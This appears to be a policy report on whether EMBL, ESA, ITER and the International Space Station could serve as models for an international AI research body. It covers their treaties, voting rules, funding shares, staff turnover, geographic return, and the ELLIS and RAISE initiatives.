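# EMBL, ESA, ITER and the International Space Station as models for an international AI research body

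## Which bodies besides CERN have been proposed as models for AI research, and why?

Several times since the Second World War, governments have jointly built scientific projects that they judged too expensive for any one of them. The best known is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve European states founded in 1954. People who want governments to do the same for artificial intelligence usually ask for a "CERN for AI". Some also cite the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL), the European Space Agency (ESA), the ITER fusion project and the International Space Station (ISS) as models. The proposals differ a good deal, so this report uses "AI body" to mean the proposed institution, whatever its legal form.

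All of the proposed models are compared with CERN. In a viewpoint from early 2026, Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, the chair and deputy chair of CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, attributed CERN's success to six features. First, it is an intergovernmental organisation, which means that states founded it by treaty and that it has its own legal personality and a council of member states. Second, it takes only public money, and no company or single government controls it. Third, each member sends one scientific and one political delegate to the council. Fourth, the treaty obliges members to pay, so projects can run for decades. Fifth, its people, money and machines are concentrated on one site. Sixth, scientists work there for a while and then take what they have learned back home.

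The other four bodies have only some of these attributes. EMBL, founded in 1974, studies living things at the level of molecules and cells. It has about thirty member states, a headquarters in Heidelberg and five other sites. Two older organisations merged in 1975 to form ESA, whose 23 members build scientific satellites, Earth-observation systems and launchers. ITER is an experimental fusion reactor being built in southern France under an agreement signed in 2006 by the United States, China, Russia, the European Union, India, Japan and South Korea. Its members contribute mostly in kind, supplying finished parts, services or staff instead of cash. The ISS is a laboratory in orbit whose first module was launched in 1998. The American, Russian, Japanese, Canadian and European space agencies run it jointly, without a separate organisation for the station.

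### How the comparisons came about

EMBL was the first of these bodies to be proposed as a model. A group of European machine-learning researchers chose it in 2018, in the open letter that began the ELLIS network. ITER and the ISS came up mostly in 2023 and 2024, and mostly in passing.

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) sketched four possible institutions and matched each with precedents. CERN and ITER are precedents for only one, an AI Safety Project. It would recruit leading researchers, give them a large supply of compute (the processing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that trains and runs AI models) and negotiate access to advanced models with the companies that own them. Ho and colleagues use the two physics projects as models for its scale but not its legal form. They note that CERN and ITER are intergovernmental, but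 a Safety Project need not be. Their precedents for spreading access to advanced AI are the vaccine alliance Gavi and the International Atomic Energy Agency's bank of nuclear fuel.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, instead grouped CERN, the ISS and ITER because of their cost. All three have fixed costs beyond the budget of any university and of some countries, so states pooled their funds. Frontier models, those at or near the best capability available, need computing clusters that also have high fixed costs. Sastry and colleagues add that all three projects involve geopolitical rivals. That is plainly true of ITER and the ISS, but for CERN their footnote cites only cooperation agreements with the Soviet Union from 1967 and observer status for Russia from 1991 to 2022, neither of which amounts to membership.

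*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) makes a more drastic proposal. Its consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to train AI models above a set amount of computing, and its members would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. One footnote cites ITER alongside CERN as a project that controls a technology by concentrating the equipment in one place, since no single nation could replicate the reactor. Another cites ITER's isolated control system as a precedent for keeping sensitive machines off outside networks. The first comparison is weak because MAGIC depends on a ban, while no ban is needed to prevent a second ITER. Neither footnote discusses how ITER's members split costs or make decisions.

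In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI, briefly names the ISS, ITER and the satellite operator Intelsat as interesting analogies. Brundage still uses the phrase "CERN for AI", slightly preferring it to "Manhattan Project for AI", but is unsure whether to keep using it. Brundage considers the label a smaller problem than the lack of a detailed plan that fits the incentives of companies and governments.

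Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, considers CERN, the ISS and ITER as models but prefers the American-led programme that developed the F-35 fighter jet. Allies joined that programme in three tiers, according to how much they paid, and their tier determined how much technology they received and how early they got aircraft. Belfield thinks this tiered arrangement suits a strategic technology better, though he concedes that the F-35 programme is notorious for cost overruns and delays.

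These papers have overlapping authors. Brundage co-wrote both Ho et al. and Sastry et al., and Belfield co-wrote the latter. CERN, the ISS and ITER therefore probably appear together repeatedly because a few people reused the same idea, not because several people reached it independently.

Nobody appears to have worked out a plan for an AI body modelled on ESA or the ISS, though both have been suggested as models. The closest for ESA is a talk in Brussels by Leopold Summerer, who heads its Advanced Concepts and Studies Office. He said that Europe had started behind in space, pooled its resources, mixed competition with cooperation and ended up with a competitive industry, and he saw no good reason why AI should be different. The talk, as Dargan reports it in *Europe’s Moonshot Ambitions for AI*, did not cover votes, contracts or budgets. The association euRobotics also lists ESA, after CERN,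 as a case of Europe responding to foreign dominance. In *Global Public Benefit AI Lab*, Guerreschi names the ISS as one model but prefers the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put nuclear development under an international authority. The economist Stephen Roach hopes for a "space station model" between the United States and China, according to a reader of his newsletter, who thinks two rival blocs are more likely.

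EMBL has stronger backing as a model, since the laboratory has proposed itself. In June 2025 it responded to a European Commission consultation together with CERN, the astronomy organisation ESO and the neutron research centre ILL. Their paper, *A European Strategy for AI in Science* (2025), recommends a high-level AI Research Council above a small number of Centres of Excellence, some of them inside existing research organisations. The four would be obvious hosts, so their confidence in their own governance models may partly reflect self-interest.

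### Three different jobs

Proposals for an international AI research body differ on its purpose. It could do safety research, finding out how to make AI systems reliable and hard to misuse. It could also provide shared compute by buying or reserving machines and dividing the time among researchers. The most ambitious option is for the body to build frontier models itself, as in Brundage's, Belfield's and the MAGIC proposals.

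Sastry and colleagues list versions of all three, plus a "CERN for AI for Good" that would work on things like clean energy and medical research. They don't choose between them, though the choice determines most of what the institution would need. A safety body needs access to other people's models. Chatham House argues that a CERN-like organisation would need privileged access to industry laboratories' models and the data behind them. Ho and colleagues are a little more hopeful. They argue that researchers can write tests for dangerous capabilities using the same remote access as paying customers, and that those who study a model's inner workings need the model itself but could often use an older one.

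A body that shares computing power needs money and a fair way to allocate machine time. It could publish nearly everything, but a body that builds frontier models could not. Two documents that appeal to CERN differ on openness. In one, CERN, EMBL, ESO and ILL cite their long record of open science and open data as a reason to trust them with AI. In the other, the MAGIC proposal, scientists would sign non-disclosure agreements backed by the threat of prison.

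### Where AI differs from a physics machine

An international AI body would have to catch up with companies, which CERN never had to do, and the gap is very large. Belfield estimated in 2024 that, if trends held, the data centre for a frontier training run in 2030 would draw 5 gigawatts, about what the largest nuclear plants supply, and require cumulative investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. Almost no company could afford that apart from Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, their AI partners and their Chinese equivalents. Guerreschi puts CERN's annual budget at $1.2 billion. The computer scientist Pierre Baldi, who wants a publicly funded AI "telescope", cites the James Webb Space Telescope and CERN's Large Hadron Collider, which cost roughly $10 billion each over their lifetimes, as evidence that societies can pay for science on this scale when the political will exists. The data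 centre in Belfield's estimate would cost well over ten times as much as either.

The United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the EU 5%, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), which argues for a partnership of mid-sized states.

The Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008 and is still the most powerful collider in the world, but chips lose value much faster. Sastry and colleagues raise this problem when they consider whether governments could stockpile chips, because hardware progress would reduce the value of the stockpile over time. An AI body that spent its founding budget on one large machine would find it outdated within a few years.

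AI models also become outdated quickly. Ho and colleagues observed in 2023 that systems at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. They cite estimates that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. Meanwhile, developers have used far more of it. GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much as GPT-2, by Belfield's figures. A council that approved a research programme at one annual meeting could be dealing with quite different models by the next.

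Finally, people can sell, steal or do harm with what an AI laboratory produces. Belfield considers this the serious flaw in the comparison with CERN, the ISS and ITER, which he describes as mainly scientific projects with little military significance. Ho and colleagues point out that even at a body that does only safety research, visiting researchers could copy a model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that make up the model) or imitate the model by studying its answers, so companies may refuse access.

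### Is CERN the wrong model?

The legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2024), in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, thinks a CERN for AI is unlikely to work. A few neighbouring countries with similar values founded CERN after the Second World War, when enthusiasm for international institutions was at its height. Several of them later mothballed their own physics laboratories and sent the money and staff to Geneva. Frazier sees no similar willingness to pool resources in AI. South Korea wants to be among the top three AI powers, France is paying for national champions, and the United States restricts chip exports to China. Even allies like the United States and Japan struggle to share sensitive research.

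CERN also had an easier subject. Its convention limits it to pure and fundamental research and excludes military work, which spared its members disputes over revenue. AI has no such clear boundary. Frazier asks whether a body for AI risk research would only test the models that companies submit or also develop remedies, and he expects members to become more hesitant each time the mission grows.

Frazier's preferred alternative is a counterpart to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which convenes experts to summarise existing research but does none of its own. An AI version would cost less and suit a field whose experts are scattered. He acknowledges that the IPCC takes six or seven years over each round of assessments, and that it lost nearly half its annual operating money when the United States stopped its voluntary payments in 2017. Frazier considers only risk research,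 however, and a review panel would not provide shared compute or a publicly owned frontier model.

Defenders of the CERN model draw the opposite conclusion from the same history. Hoos and Irgens write that in 1954 Europe was losing its best scientists to America and no European state could match the superpowers alone, and they see the same situation in AI today. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that has published its own plan for a European CERN for AI, adds that competing in large general-purpose models takes more investment than any one European player can make.

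This is a fair answer on origins, provided that membership stays narrow. Hoos and Irgens want a coalition of EU states and like-minded countries, which would not require the United States and China to agree. The answer is much less convincing on subject matter. They want the laboratory to restore Europe's "technological sovereignty", so someone would have to turn its results into products. None of the six attributes covers who would own those products, and one excludes private money.

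The defenders also disagree with other Europeans about having a single site. Scientific advisers to the European Commission proposed a distributed institute, and in *How Europe can show leadership for AI in science* they recall Hoos's objection that a moonshot "needs a visible focal point". They found no consensus among scientists. A single site is not technically necessary for AI research in the way it is for particle physics, because researchers can use a cluster of chips from anywhere. The MAGIC proposal, though it emphasises one secure facility, acknowledges that its scientists would not strictly need to move. CERN itself relies on 170 data centres in 36 countries to analyse its results, by Frazier's count. One site may still help with recruitment and with guarding secrets.

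### Five tests

An institution's reputation is a poor guide to whether its design would suit AI. These questions follow from the differences above, and the history of each of the four bodies provides evidence on them.

1. **Who pays?** CERN scales contributions to national income and promises no member that the money will come back as contracts. ESA does promise something close to that, under a rule called geographic return. The answer affects both how much a body can raise and how well it spends it.
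2. **Who decides?** Each CERN member has one vote, and the council normally looks for consensus. That may be harder to accept for a state that supplies most of the chips.
3. **How fast can it act?** A frontier model can be out of date within a year. A body that needs unanimous consent to alter its plans could spend years building the wrong thing.
4. **How does it handle secrets and commercial value?** Ho and colleagues suggest publishing safety findings for everyone and licensing other inventions cheaply to members, and they cite CERN's own approach to intellectual property. That leaves open what to do with a result too dangerous to publish.
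5. **Can rivals belong?** Belfield calls a joint American and Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable. A proposal in Lawfare would have the two governments fund exactly that, a laboratory named OpenSeek, with one base model and a separately adapted version for each country. Sastry and colleagues suggest that rivals could start small and raise their investments in step, so that each has less left over for a secret project of its own.

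## What did the ELLIS scientists want to copy from EMBL, and what did they get?

In a 2018 letter, machine-learning researchers proposed a laboratory modelled on EMBL, called ELLIS (the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems). The network that grew out of the letter only partly resembles EMBL.

### How EMBL works

Europhysics News (1973) reported that EMBL's founding governments had modelled their agreement on CERN's convention. They expected one-off costs of about $11 million and running costs rising to $4.2 million a year. West Germany provided the site in Heidelberg and gave another 12 million marks.

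The terms are in EMBL's *Agreement establishing the European Molecular Biology Laboratory* (2012), a reprint of the treaty. EMBL does basic research in molecular biology, concentrating on work that national institutions can't easily do. It must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. Each member state sends up to two delegates to the council and has one vote, which it loses if it falls two years behind with its payments. The director-general hires the staff, and none of them may take instructions from a government.

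EMBL's members pay according to national income, and its council recalculates the shares every three years. The council may adjust the share of a poorer country, or of one that would otherwise pay more than 30% of the total. If the United States joined an AI body on these terms, it would almost certainly qualify for an adjustment under the 30% rule.

EMBL's funding is dependable because the council now sets a spending ceiling and a minimum period for which members must take part every five years, by unanimous vote. Only another unanimous vote can change either. Annual budgets need a two-thirds majority of the members voting. Those in favour must also supply two-thirds of the contributions, unless only one member votes against. On the 2025 figures, Germany could not block a budget alone, but it could with either Britain or France. Under the council rules in EMBL (2025), an abstention counts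 as not voting, so a government can let a unanimous decision pass without endorsing it.

EMBL (2026) reported an income of €373.6 million for 2025. Its 29 members paid €161.7 million of that in ordinary contributions, ranging from Germany's €33.2 million to Montenegro's €48,000. Britain was the second-largest payer; it has left the EU, but EMBL is not an EU body. Together with payments from Australia, an associate member without a vote, and extra British money for data infrastructure, these contributions made up 47% of income. EMBL calls this the majority, although it is less than half. Most of the rest was research grants, donations, fees and other receipts. Two-thirds of the spending went on staff and only 6% on equipment.

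EMBL has always planned to work from several sites. The 1973 scheme included outstations in Hamburg and Grenoble, where biologists could work beside large physics machines that other laboratories ran, without EMBL having to build its own. EMBL now also has sites in Barcelona, Rome and Hinxton, near Cambridge.

### Why most of its scientists have to leave

Most EMBL scientists can stay no longer than nine years. The treaty doesn't set this limit and leaves conditions of employment to staff rules that the council adopts. New group leaders, usually in their first independent post, get a five-year contract. According to EMBL's *Group leader recruitment*, they can extend it to a total of nine years only after a favourable review by the scientific advisory committee, a group of outside experts. The same nine-year terms applied to an administrative job advertised in Science|Business' *EMBL is seeking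 an International Relations Officer*.

The rule has exceptions. Ewan Birney writes that it covers "the majority" of EMBL's scientists. He joined EMBL's bioinformatics institute around 2000 and still led a research group there more than twenty years later. Stephen Cusack, who received an award from EMBL this year, looked back on 46 years at the Grenoble site (EMBL, 2026).

The turnover is meant mainly to bring in people with new ideas and free posts for new subjects, as EMBL's *People, Processes, and Places* (2023) explains, and to send trained people back to the countries that pay for the laboratory. About 20% of the personnel leave each year, and nearly 81% of those take jobs in member states, according to EMBL's *Integrating European Life Sciences*. *The changing career paths of PhDs and postdocs trained at EMBL* reports similar figures for 2,035 former students and postdocs, with 60% in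 the EU, 20% elsewhere in Europe and 11% in the United States. Some leavers start institutes. Anthony Hyman, for example, led a group in Heidelberg from 1993 to 1999, co-founded a Max Planck institute in Dresden and has now returned as director general, as Science|Business' *Anthony Hyman appointed EMBL director general* reported.

All of this depends on leavers finding good jobs in Europe. The ELLIS scientists doubted that their own field could rely on that.

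### The letter of April 2018

The signatories of the ELLIS open letter of 24 April 2018 came from Germany, France, Britain, Israel, the Netherlands and Switzerland, according to Cyber Valley's *Initiative to establish a European Lab for Learning & Intelligent Systems*. All six countries were founding members of EMBL. The signatories complained that American companies were constantly trying to hire nearly all the top people at Europe's few leading centres.

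The ELLIS scientists proposed an intergovernmental organisation "like" EMBL, with laboratories at the best academic sites in several countries. Each laboratory would need about €100 million for infrastructure and an annual budget rising to €30 million over ten years. Researchers could split their time between ELLIS and a university or company, found start-ups in which ELLIS would take a modest share, and publish work that industry and the public had funded jointly. The scientists wanted ELLIS to start in 2018 because they considered existing funding schemes too slow.

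That date left the ELLIS signatories eight months to set up a treaty organisation, which was never realistic. European governments signed an agreement to set up a standing conference on molecular biology in 1969, approved the plan for a laboratory in 1972 and founded EMBL in 1974.

In a later addition to the letter, the scientists said that researchers from other countries would choose the fellows in any given country, so that nobody would come under pressure to appoint a national colleague. Each host country would pay for its own laboratory's infrastructure and running costs. This was a significant departure from EMBL, whose members pay into one budget for the whole laboratory. Finance ministries probably find it easier to accept spending mainly on a laboratory in their own country, but that leaves little for shared facilities or for countries too poor to host a laboratory.

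ELLIS would also offer permanent careers instead of copying EMBL's staff turnover. It would decide on tenure within four years of hiring a young researcher, and senior people would normally have permanent posts from the start. The signatories presented permanent careers as a way to stop researchers leaving for the United States. Because machine learning is "more competitive", they also expected to need better packages than EMBL's, which are described as attractive in a footnote. Joint appointments with industry would help.

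The signatories were probably right about the job market. EMBL's nine-year limit on appointments spreads biologists around Europe, but in machine learning a similar limit might have sent researchers to the companies that were already trying to hire them. Still, the signatories' name for their subject, "machine learning & perception", already sounds dated, and a laboratory that filled up with permanent staff in 2018 would have found it harder to change direction as the field changed.

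### What they got

The first result was the ELLIS Society, an association of scientists introduced in December 2018 at NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conference. Bosch, Siemens, Amazon, Facebook and Google supported it, although recruiting by American companies had been one of the reasons for the letter.

The following April, ELLIS's *Leading European AI scientists issue a call to action* (2019) acknowledged that an EMBL-like legal and financial basis would take a strong commitment from national governments, and asked willing countries to form a working group. Meanwhile, the scientists would set up smaller "ELLIS units" inside existing institutes, which they could do without governments. They also called computing capacity a limiting factor and wanted a country of Germany's size to spend €25 million on it that year, with about four times as much across Europe.

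The ELLIS position paper, from around 2020, describes considerable progress on the part of the plan that did not need governments. ELLIS had eleven fellowship programmes, based on a Canadian model, and a joint PhD programme under way. Each unit had to invest at least €1.5 million a year for at least five years, a twentieth of the annual budget the letter envisaged for one laboratory. Together, the first units promised more than €200 million of their own money. Over five years, that is about €40 million a year for all the units, not much more than the letter envisaged for a single laboratory. The EU agreed to add €12 million.

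ELLIS conceded that the path to an intergovernmental organisation was "more complex". It listed options including a working group of motivated countries and action by regional governments, which might move faster than national ones. The German state of Baden-Württemberg had already reserved money for an institute.

EMBL later joined the network it had inspired. Its Heidelberg scientists founded an ELLIS unit with the city's university and the German Cancer Research Center. At the time, the network had 28 units in 14 countries, according to EMBL's *Bridging artificial intelligence and the life sciences*.

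### The 2025 proposal and RAISE

In a joint paper of June 2025, CERN, EMBL, ESO and ILL proposed something between a new treaty organisation and a loose network. An AI Research Council would set the strategy, and the centres under it would carry out the research and provide services and training. The centres would work with several consortia, including ELLIS. The four organisations also offered to help divide computing time fairly among scientists and asked the EU to reserve part of its planned AI data centres for research.

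Putting some of the centres inside existing organisations would save years of negotiation, because those organisations already have treaties, buildings and staff rules. But the four did not propose a budget or say who would appoint the council or how it would vote, which are the matters the EMBL agreement settles in most detail.

The ELLIS scientists were responding to the European Commission's plan for RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025) described it as a virtual institute and a future "CERN for AI". The Commission launched the pilot in Copenhagen in November 2025, at a summit that EMBL helped to organise. According to CEPIS's *EU Launches €107 Million RAISE Pilot to Boost AI-Driven Scientific Research*, the pilot gets €107 million from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. CEPIS also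 lists €600 million for access to "gigafactories", the EU's planned large AI data centres, and ERA Portal Austria (2025) also lists €75 million for training and a €3 million coordination grant.

RAISE is a set of EU grants under a common name, not backed by a treaty between states. For research on AI itself, the Commission invited a consortium of existing institutes to apply, in a call reproduced in CORDIS's *Apply AI*. For the use of AI in other sciences, it wanted networks of laboratories, and its *Thematic Networks of Excellence for AI in Science* begins with materials science. According to ERA Portal Austria's *Call for experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board is closing soon* (2026), RAISE was still in its pilot phase at the end of August 2026, and the Commission was recruiting an academic advisory board. The board is supposed to help steer the programme, but unlike EMBL's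 council, an advisory board does not control a budget.

The amounts are modest for a project likened to CERN. Excluding the money for computing access, the whole pilot costs less than EMBL's members pay in ordinary contributions in one year. RAISE could grow, since the European Commission promises in *Commission launches Resource for AI Science in Europe* to develop it under the EU budget for 2028 to 2034. According to Martel Innovate's *EU Council agrees negotiating position on next research framework programme FP10*, the EU institutions were still negotiating the research part of that budget in mid-2026, and the European Parliament was due to vote in October.

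### Was the network the part worth having?

The ELLIS scientists had an association within eight months and units within about two years, without having to wait for any parliament. Biology went through a similar sequence. The European Molecular Biology Organisation, a scientists' body, existed before EMBL, and the EMBL treaty acknowledges its proposals. That precedent suggests ELLIS could still turn into something larger.

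Several of EMBL's better practices don't need a treaty either. Partner institutes in the Nordic countries, Hungary, Poland and Australia have adopted features of its model, including staff turnover and regular outside review. The Nordic partnership alone had about 25 research groups, 600 people and a budget of nearly €60 million. EMBL admits that turnover can be hard to establish at national level, but the partner institutes' experience suggests it is possible.

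ELLIS did not get a large common budget. EMBL can start a new line of research and pay for it centrally, and it spends 27% of its money on scientific services, including databases that millions of people use. ELLIS units mostly bring their own money. A network funded this way can organise exchanges and train students very well, but it has trouble buying a large shared computer or moving money from a weak site to a strong one. When the ELLIS scientists ran short of computing in 2019, their solution was for each country to buy more.

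So the loss is real, but it is more a loss of pooled, guaranteed money than of a treaty. A treaty is one proven way to get such money. The EU budget could also provide it if RAISE moved from short grants to a long commitment. Neither would necessarily have solved the problem that prompted the letter, because a treaty does not enable a public laboratory to match company salaries. Even the plan for a full ELLIS relied on part-time jobs in industry to make up the difference.

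### A research body that trains no frontier models

EMBL is an encouraging precedent for an AI body that studied safety or supported other people's research. About thirty states have kept it going for decades, at a cost that is small even for the largest contributor. The main financial difference is that an AI body would need to spend far more than 6% of its budget on equipment. It could follow the example of EMBL's outstations in Hamburg and Grenoble and place its groups next to data centres that others own. The body would pay for time on the machines, and the owners would replace ageing chips.

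EMBL plans five years at a time, but it treats its programme as "a broad guideline rather than a detailed directive". During the pandemic, it set up a portal for COVID-19 data at no extra cost to its members. An AI body could likewise change its research topics without waiting for the next plan. It would have more difficulty if it suddenly needed several times as much computing, because a single government's vote could stop the council from raising the spending ceiling.

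Two of EMBL's rules would need rewriting before anyone signed. The first is the duty to make results generally available, which would be dangerous for a laboratory that discovered, say, a reliable way to remove a model's safeguards. Founders would have to provide for secrecy in the original treaty, since any later amendment to an EMBL-style treaty needs every member's acceptance. The second is the nine-year limit, which would suit a safety body if the people leaving went to regulators and public testing institutes. If most went to AI companies, governments would be paying to train the companies' staff. The secondments proposed in the ELLIS letter are a possible compromise, since a researcher could spend a few years at the international body and keep a permanent job at a university.

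EMBL has also shown how a public laboratory can help a company that builds powerful models. Its bioinformatics institute works with Google DeepMind on the public database for AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Agata Laydon of Google DeepMind says the institute's decades of experience in managing data helped AlphaFold reach scientists around the world. Both sides gained from that arrangement. A safety laboratory would want access to unreleased models to look for faults, which companies would welcome less, and nothing in EMBL's treaty would oblige them to grant it.

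## How do ESA and the International Space Station divide money, work and control?

EMBL's members all pay for the same laboratory. ESA lets each government choose most of what it pays for, then tries to spend that money in the government's own country. The ISS partners have no common budget for building the station. Each partner builds and runs its own part.

### What ESA's members must fund and what they may

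The *Convention for the establishment of a European Space Agency* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1983) gives each member state one vote on ESA's council. Most decisions need a simple majority of the states voting. The annual general budget and the choice of director general need two-thirds of all members, and admitting a new member takes a unanimous vote.

Every ESA member must fund the mandatory programmes, which cover space science and basic activities such as education and studies of future projects. Members pay according to national income, but none has to pay more than 25% of the total. The council sets the budget for five years by unanimous vote, and sets a new five-year budget towards the end of the third year. Because the old budget still has two years to run, a deadlock wouldn't immediately cut off funding for a spacecraft that takes ten years to build.

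The optional programmes include rockets and most satellites. A majority of all members must accept one before it can start. Any state that wants to stay out then has three months to declare that it is "not interested". Contributions again follow national income unless the participants unanimously agree otherwise, and in practice each government names the sum it will pay. States outside a programme cannot vote on matters that concern only that programme. A new phase needs the agreement of two-thirds of the participants, who must also supply two-thirds of the money.

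Leaving is harder than staying out. A participant may withdraw if costs rise more than 20% above the agreed amount, but it still owes its share of the phase in progress.

Ministers last made these choices in Bremen in November 2025. ESA's director general, Josef Aschbacher, asked them for €22.254 billion over three years and got €22.07 billion, according to *ESA Member States Pledge Record Level of Funding* (2025). ESA (2025) raised the total to €22.3 billion a few days later, when it had the final figures. It put the increase over the 2022 meeting at 31%, or 17% after inflation. ESA also kept subscriptions to a new security and crisis-response programme open into 2026 so that governments could add to their pledges.

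Germany pledged about €5.1 billion in ESA's accounting terms, or 23% of the total, according to DLR's *Germany invests 5.4 billion euros in the future of European space* (2025). Governments offered more than ESA had requested for science and technology. European Spaceflight's *Exploration and the UK Emerge as the Biggest Losers of CM25* (2025) identified human and robotic exploration and the British contribution as the losers. At ESA, a government that dislikes one line of research can pay less for it, whereas under EMBL's rules it would have to argue about the whole budget.

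### Geographic return

ESA measures geographic return by dividing a state's share of contracts by its share of contributions. A state that pays 10% of the money and receives 8% of the contracts has a return of 0.8. ESA weights contracts by technological interest, so a euro spent designing an engine can count for more than a euro spent on routine work.

The ideal return is 1. ESA calculates each state's overall return across its programmes every quarter and reviews it formally every three years. The Convention initially set a floor of 0.8, which the council may raise but never lower. The state in the example has a return of exactly 0.8, so ESA would have to act only if that return fell or the council had set a higher floor. The director general would then propose ways to correct the shortfall within a year under the normal contracting rules. If that failed, correcting the shortfall would take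 precedence over those rules, and a company could win work mainly because of its location.

The case for the rule is largely political. A minister asking parliament for space money can promise that most of it will come back as skilled jobs, and a country with no space industry can use its contributions to build one. Without that promise, some governments would probably pay less or spend the money on national projects. The record total pledged in Bremen is consistent with this, although worries about security account for some of it.

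In his 2024 report to the European Commission on competitiveness, Mario Draghi argued that geographic return splits up supply chains, duplicates factories and directs money away from the most competitive firms, and he recommended phasing it out. Geographic return can also slow projects down. Countries' shares change with every round of subscriptions, so a main contractor may have to look for suppliers in particular countries before it can settle a design.

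ESA has conceded part of this. In *The European Space Context after ESA's 2025 Ministerial Council Meeting*, Aschbacher (2025) promised to update the "procurement rules and geo-return frameworks" but gave no details. He wants the result to benefit all member states, which suggests that he does not plan to abolish geo-return. ESA is already experimenting with a different approach in the European Launcher Challenge, a competition for small rockets. It preselected five companies in 2025 and then invited governments to fund them, whereas governments usually pay first and ESA then looks for work to give their industries.

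Critics of geographic return often cite Ariane 6, ESA's current heavy rocket. Ministers approved it in December 2014 for a first flight in 2020, but it first flew on 9 July 2024. Development cost roughly €4 billion, and governments have agreed to subsidise its operation by up to €340 million a year. Ariane 5 had retired a year before the first flight, so ESA had to buy launches from the American company SpaceX. The pandemic and ordinary technical problems also delayed Ariane 6, and no one can say how much of the four-year delay geographic return caused.

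ESA's predecessor in rocketry, the European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO), divided the work even more rigidly. Britain built the first stage of its Europa rocket, France the second and Germany the third, while Italy supplied the test satellites. Each government managed its own contractors, and ELDO's small secretariat had little power over them. The British stage flew well, but faults in the upper stages and in the connections between the parts caused repeated launch failures. Europa never put a satellite into orbit, and the governments cancelled it in 1973. Its successor, the first Ariane, also had parts from many countries, but France paid for well over half of it and the French space agency managed the whole project. It reached orbit on its first attempt in 1979. ELDO therefore probably failed more because it had no single responsible manager than because countries shared the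 work.

### One lead partner and four separate deals

The ISS has such a manager. Fifteen states signed the station's intergovernmental agreement in January 1998, including eleven European countries that act together as one partner. The agreement took effect on 27 March 2001, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Space Station*, nearly five months after astronauts began living on board.

The agreement, reproduced in the Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999), gives the United States the lead role in overall management. NASA is responsible for fitting the parts together, for overall safety requirements and for planning operations. The other partners manage their own programmes and can settle design questions that affect only their own hardware.

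Under the agreement, NASA has a separate memorandum with each of the other four partners' agencies or governments. Those partners have no equivalent memoranda with one another. The management boards aim for consensus. If they can't reach it, the memoranda generally allow NASA's chair to decide, with special protections for Russia.

Each partner owns the modules it supplies and keeps legal jurisdiction over them and over its own nationals on board. For patent purposes, an invention made in the Japanese laboratory counts as made in Japan. The partners also waive claims against one another for damage, so if a European cargo ship hit an American module, NASA could not sue ESA for the repairs. The waiver does not cover harm to outsiders, and its exceptions include wilful misconduct and intellectual property claims.

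A partner earns time on the station by contributing to it. NASA provides power, cooling and other services to the European and Japanese laboratories, and in return gets 46.7% of the research capacity in each. Canada gets 2.3% for its robotic arm, and Europe and Japan each keep the remaining 51% of their own laboratory. Russia keeps all of its own segment. Partners may sell or barter their shares.

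The station partners also try to pay each other in goods and services instead of cash. ESA had two connecting modules built for NASA in exchange for the shuttle launch of its Columbus laboratory, and later covered its share of the common running costs by flying cargo. Like geographic return, barter keeps the money in domestic industry, but it doesn't require anyone to calculate a return coefficient. Each partner's obligations depend on its legislature voting the funds, and the partners promise only their best efforts to obtain them. This is a weaker commitment than EMBL's or ESA's members make.

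### The cost and the delays

When President Reagan proposed the station in 1984, NASA estimated that it would cost $8 billion to develop, not counting launches or operation. In 1993, after several redesigns, NASA estimated the remaining American development cost at $17.4 billion, which left out more than $10 billion it had already spent. Two years later, Congress's auditors reached a total of $94 billion by adding the earlier spending, the shuttle flights and ten years of operation.

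The estimates of the station's cost differ almost twelvefold, mostly because they include different things, but development alone still cost several times the original figure. By 2013 the United States had spent about $75 billion, including some $31 billion on shuttle flights. ESA has estimated the total for all the partners at about €100 billion over thirty years.

Reagan wanted the station within a decade. The mid-1990s plan was to assemble it between 1997 and 2002. Assembly did not begin until November 1998, partly because Russia was late with a module, and the shuttle delivered the last major American-launched parts in 2011. The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 stopped assembly for more than three years. Europe's Columbus laboratory could reach the station only by shuttle, so it had to wait until February 2008. Russia's Nauka laboratory arrived in 2021, about fourteen years behind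 schedule.

### Why Russia is inside and China is not

The original partners signed an agreement without Russia in 1988. They invited Russia to join on 6 December 1993, and it accepted eleven days later. The current agreement cites Russia's experience with its Mir station. The United States also hoped that the work would keep unemployed Russian rocket engineers from selling their skills to other countries. It paid for the station's first module, which Russia built and launched.

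Russia's entry made the two largest partners dependent on each other. Russian engines and cargo ships kept the station at the right altitude, while the American side supplied most of the electricity. From the shuttle's retirement in 2011 until 2020, NASA could not launch astronauts itself and had to buy seats on Russian Soyuz capsules.

That dependence helps explain why the partnership survived the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. ESA ended its joint Mars mission with Russia that year and could delay its rover until it found a new partner. Neither NASA nor Russia could easily have run the station alone. Russian officials talked of leaving the station after 2024, but Russia also agreed with NASA to exchange seats on each other's spacecraft, and later committed itself to staying until 2028.

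China has never been a partner in the station. Since 2011, American law has barred NASA from using its funds to work bilaterally with China without special clearance, because Congress feared espionage and the transfer of technology with military uses. Even a Chinese experiment in a partner's laboratory would need the consent of all the partners. Exclusion kept American technology out of a joint project with China, but China built its own station, Tiangong, and has kept crews on it since 2022.

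### Retirement in 2030, or perhaps 2032

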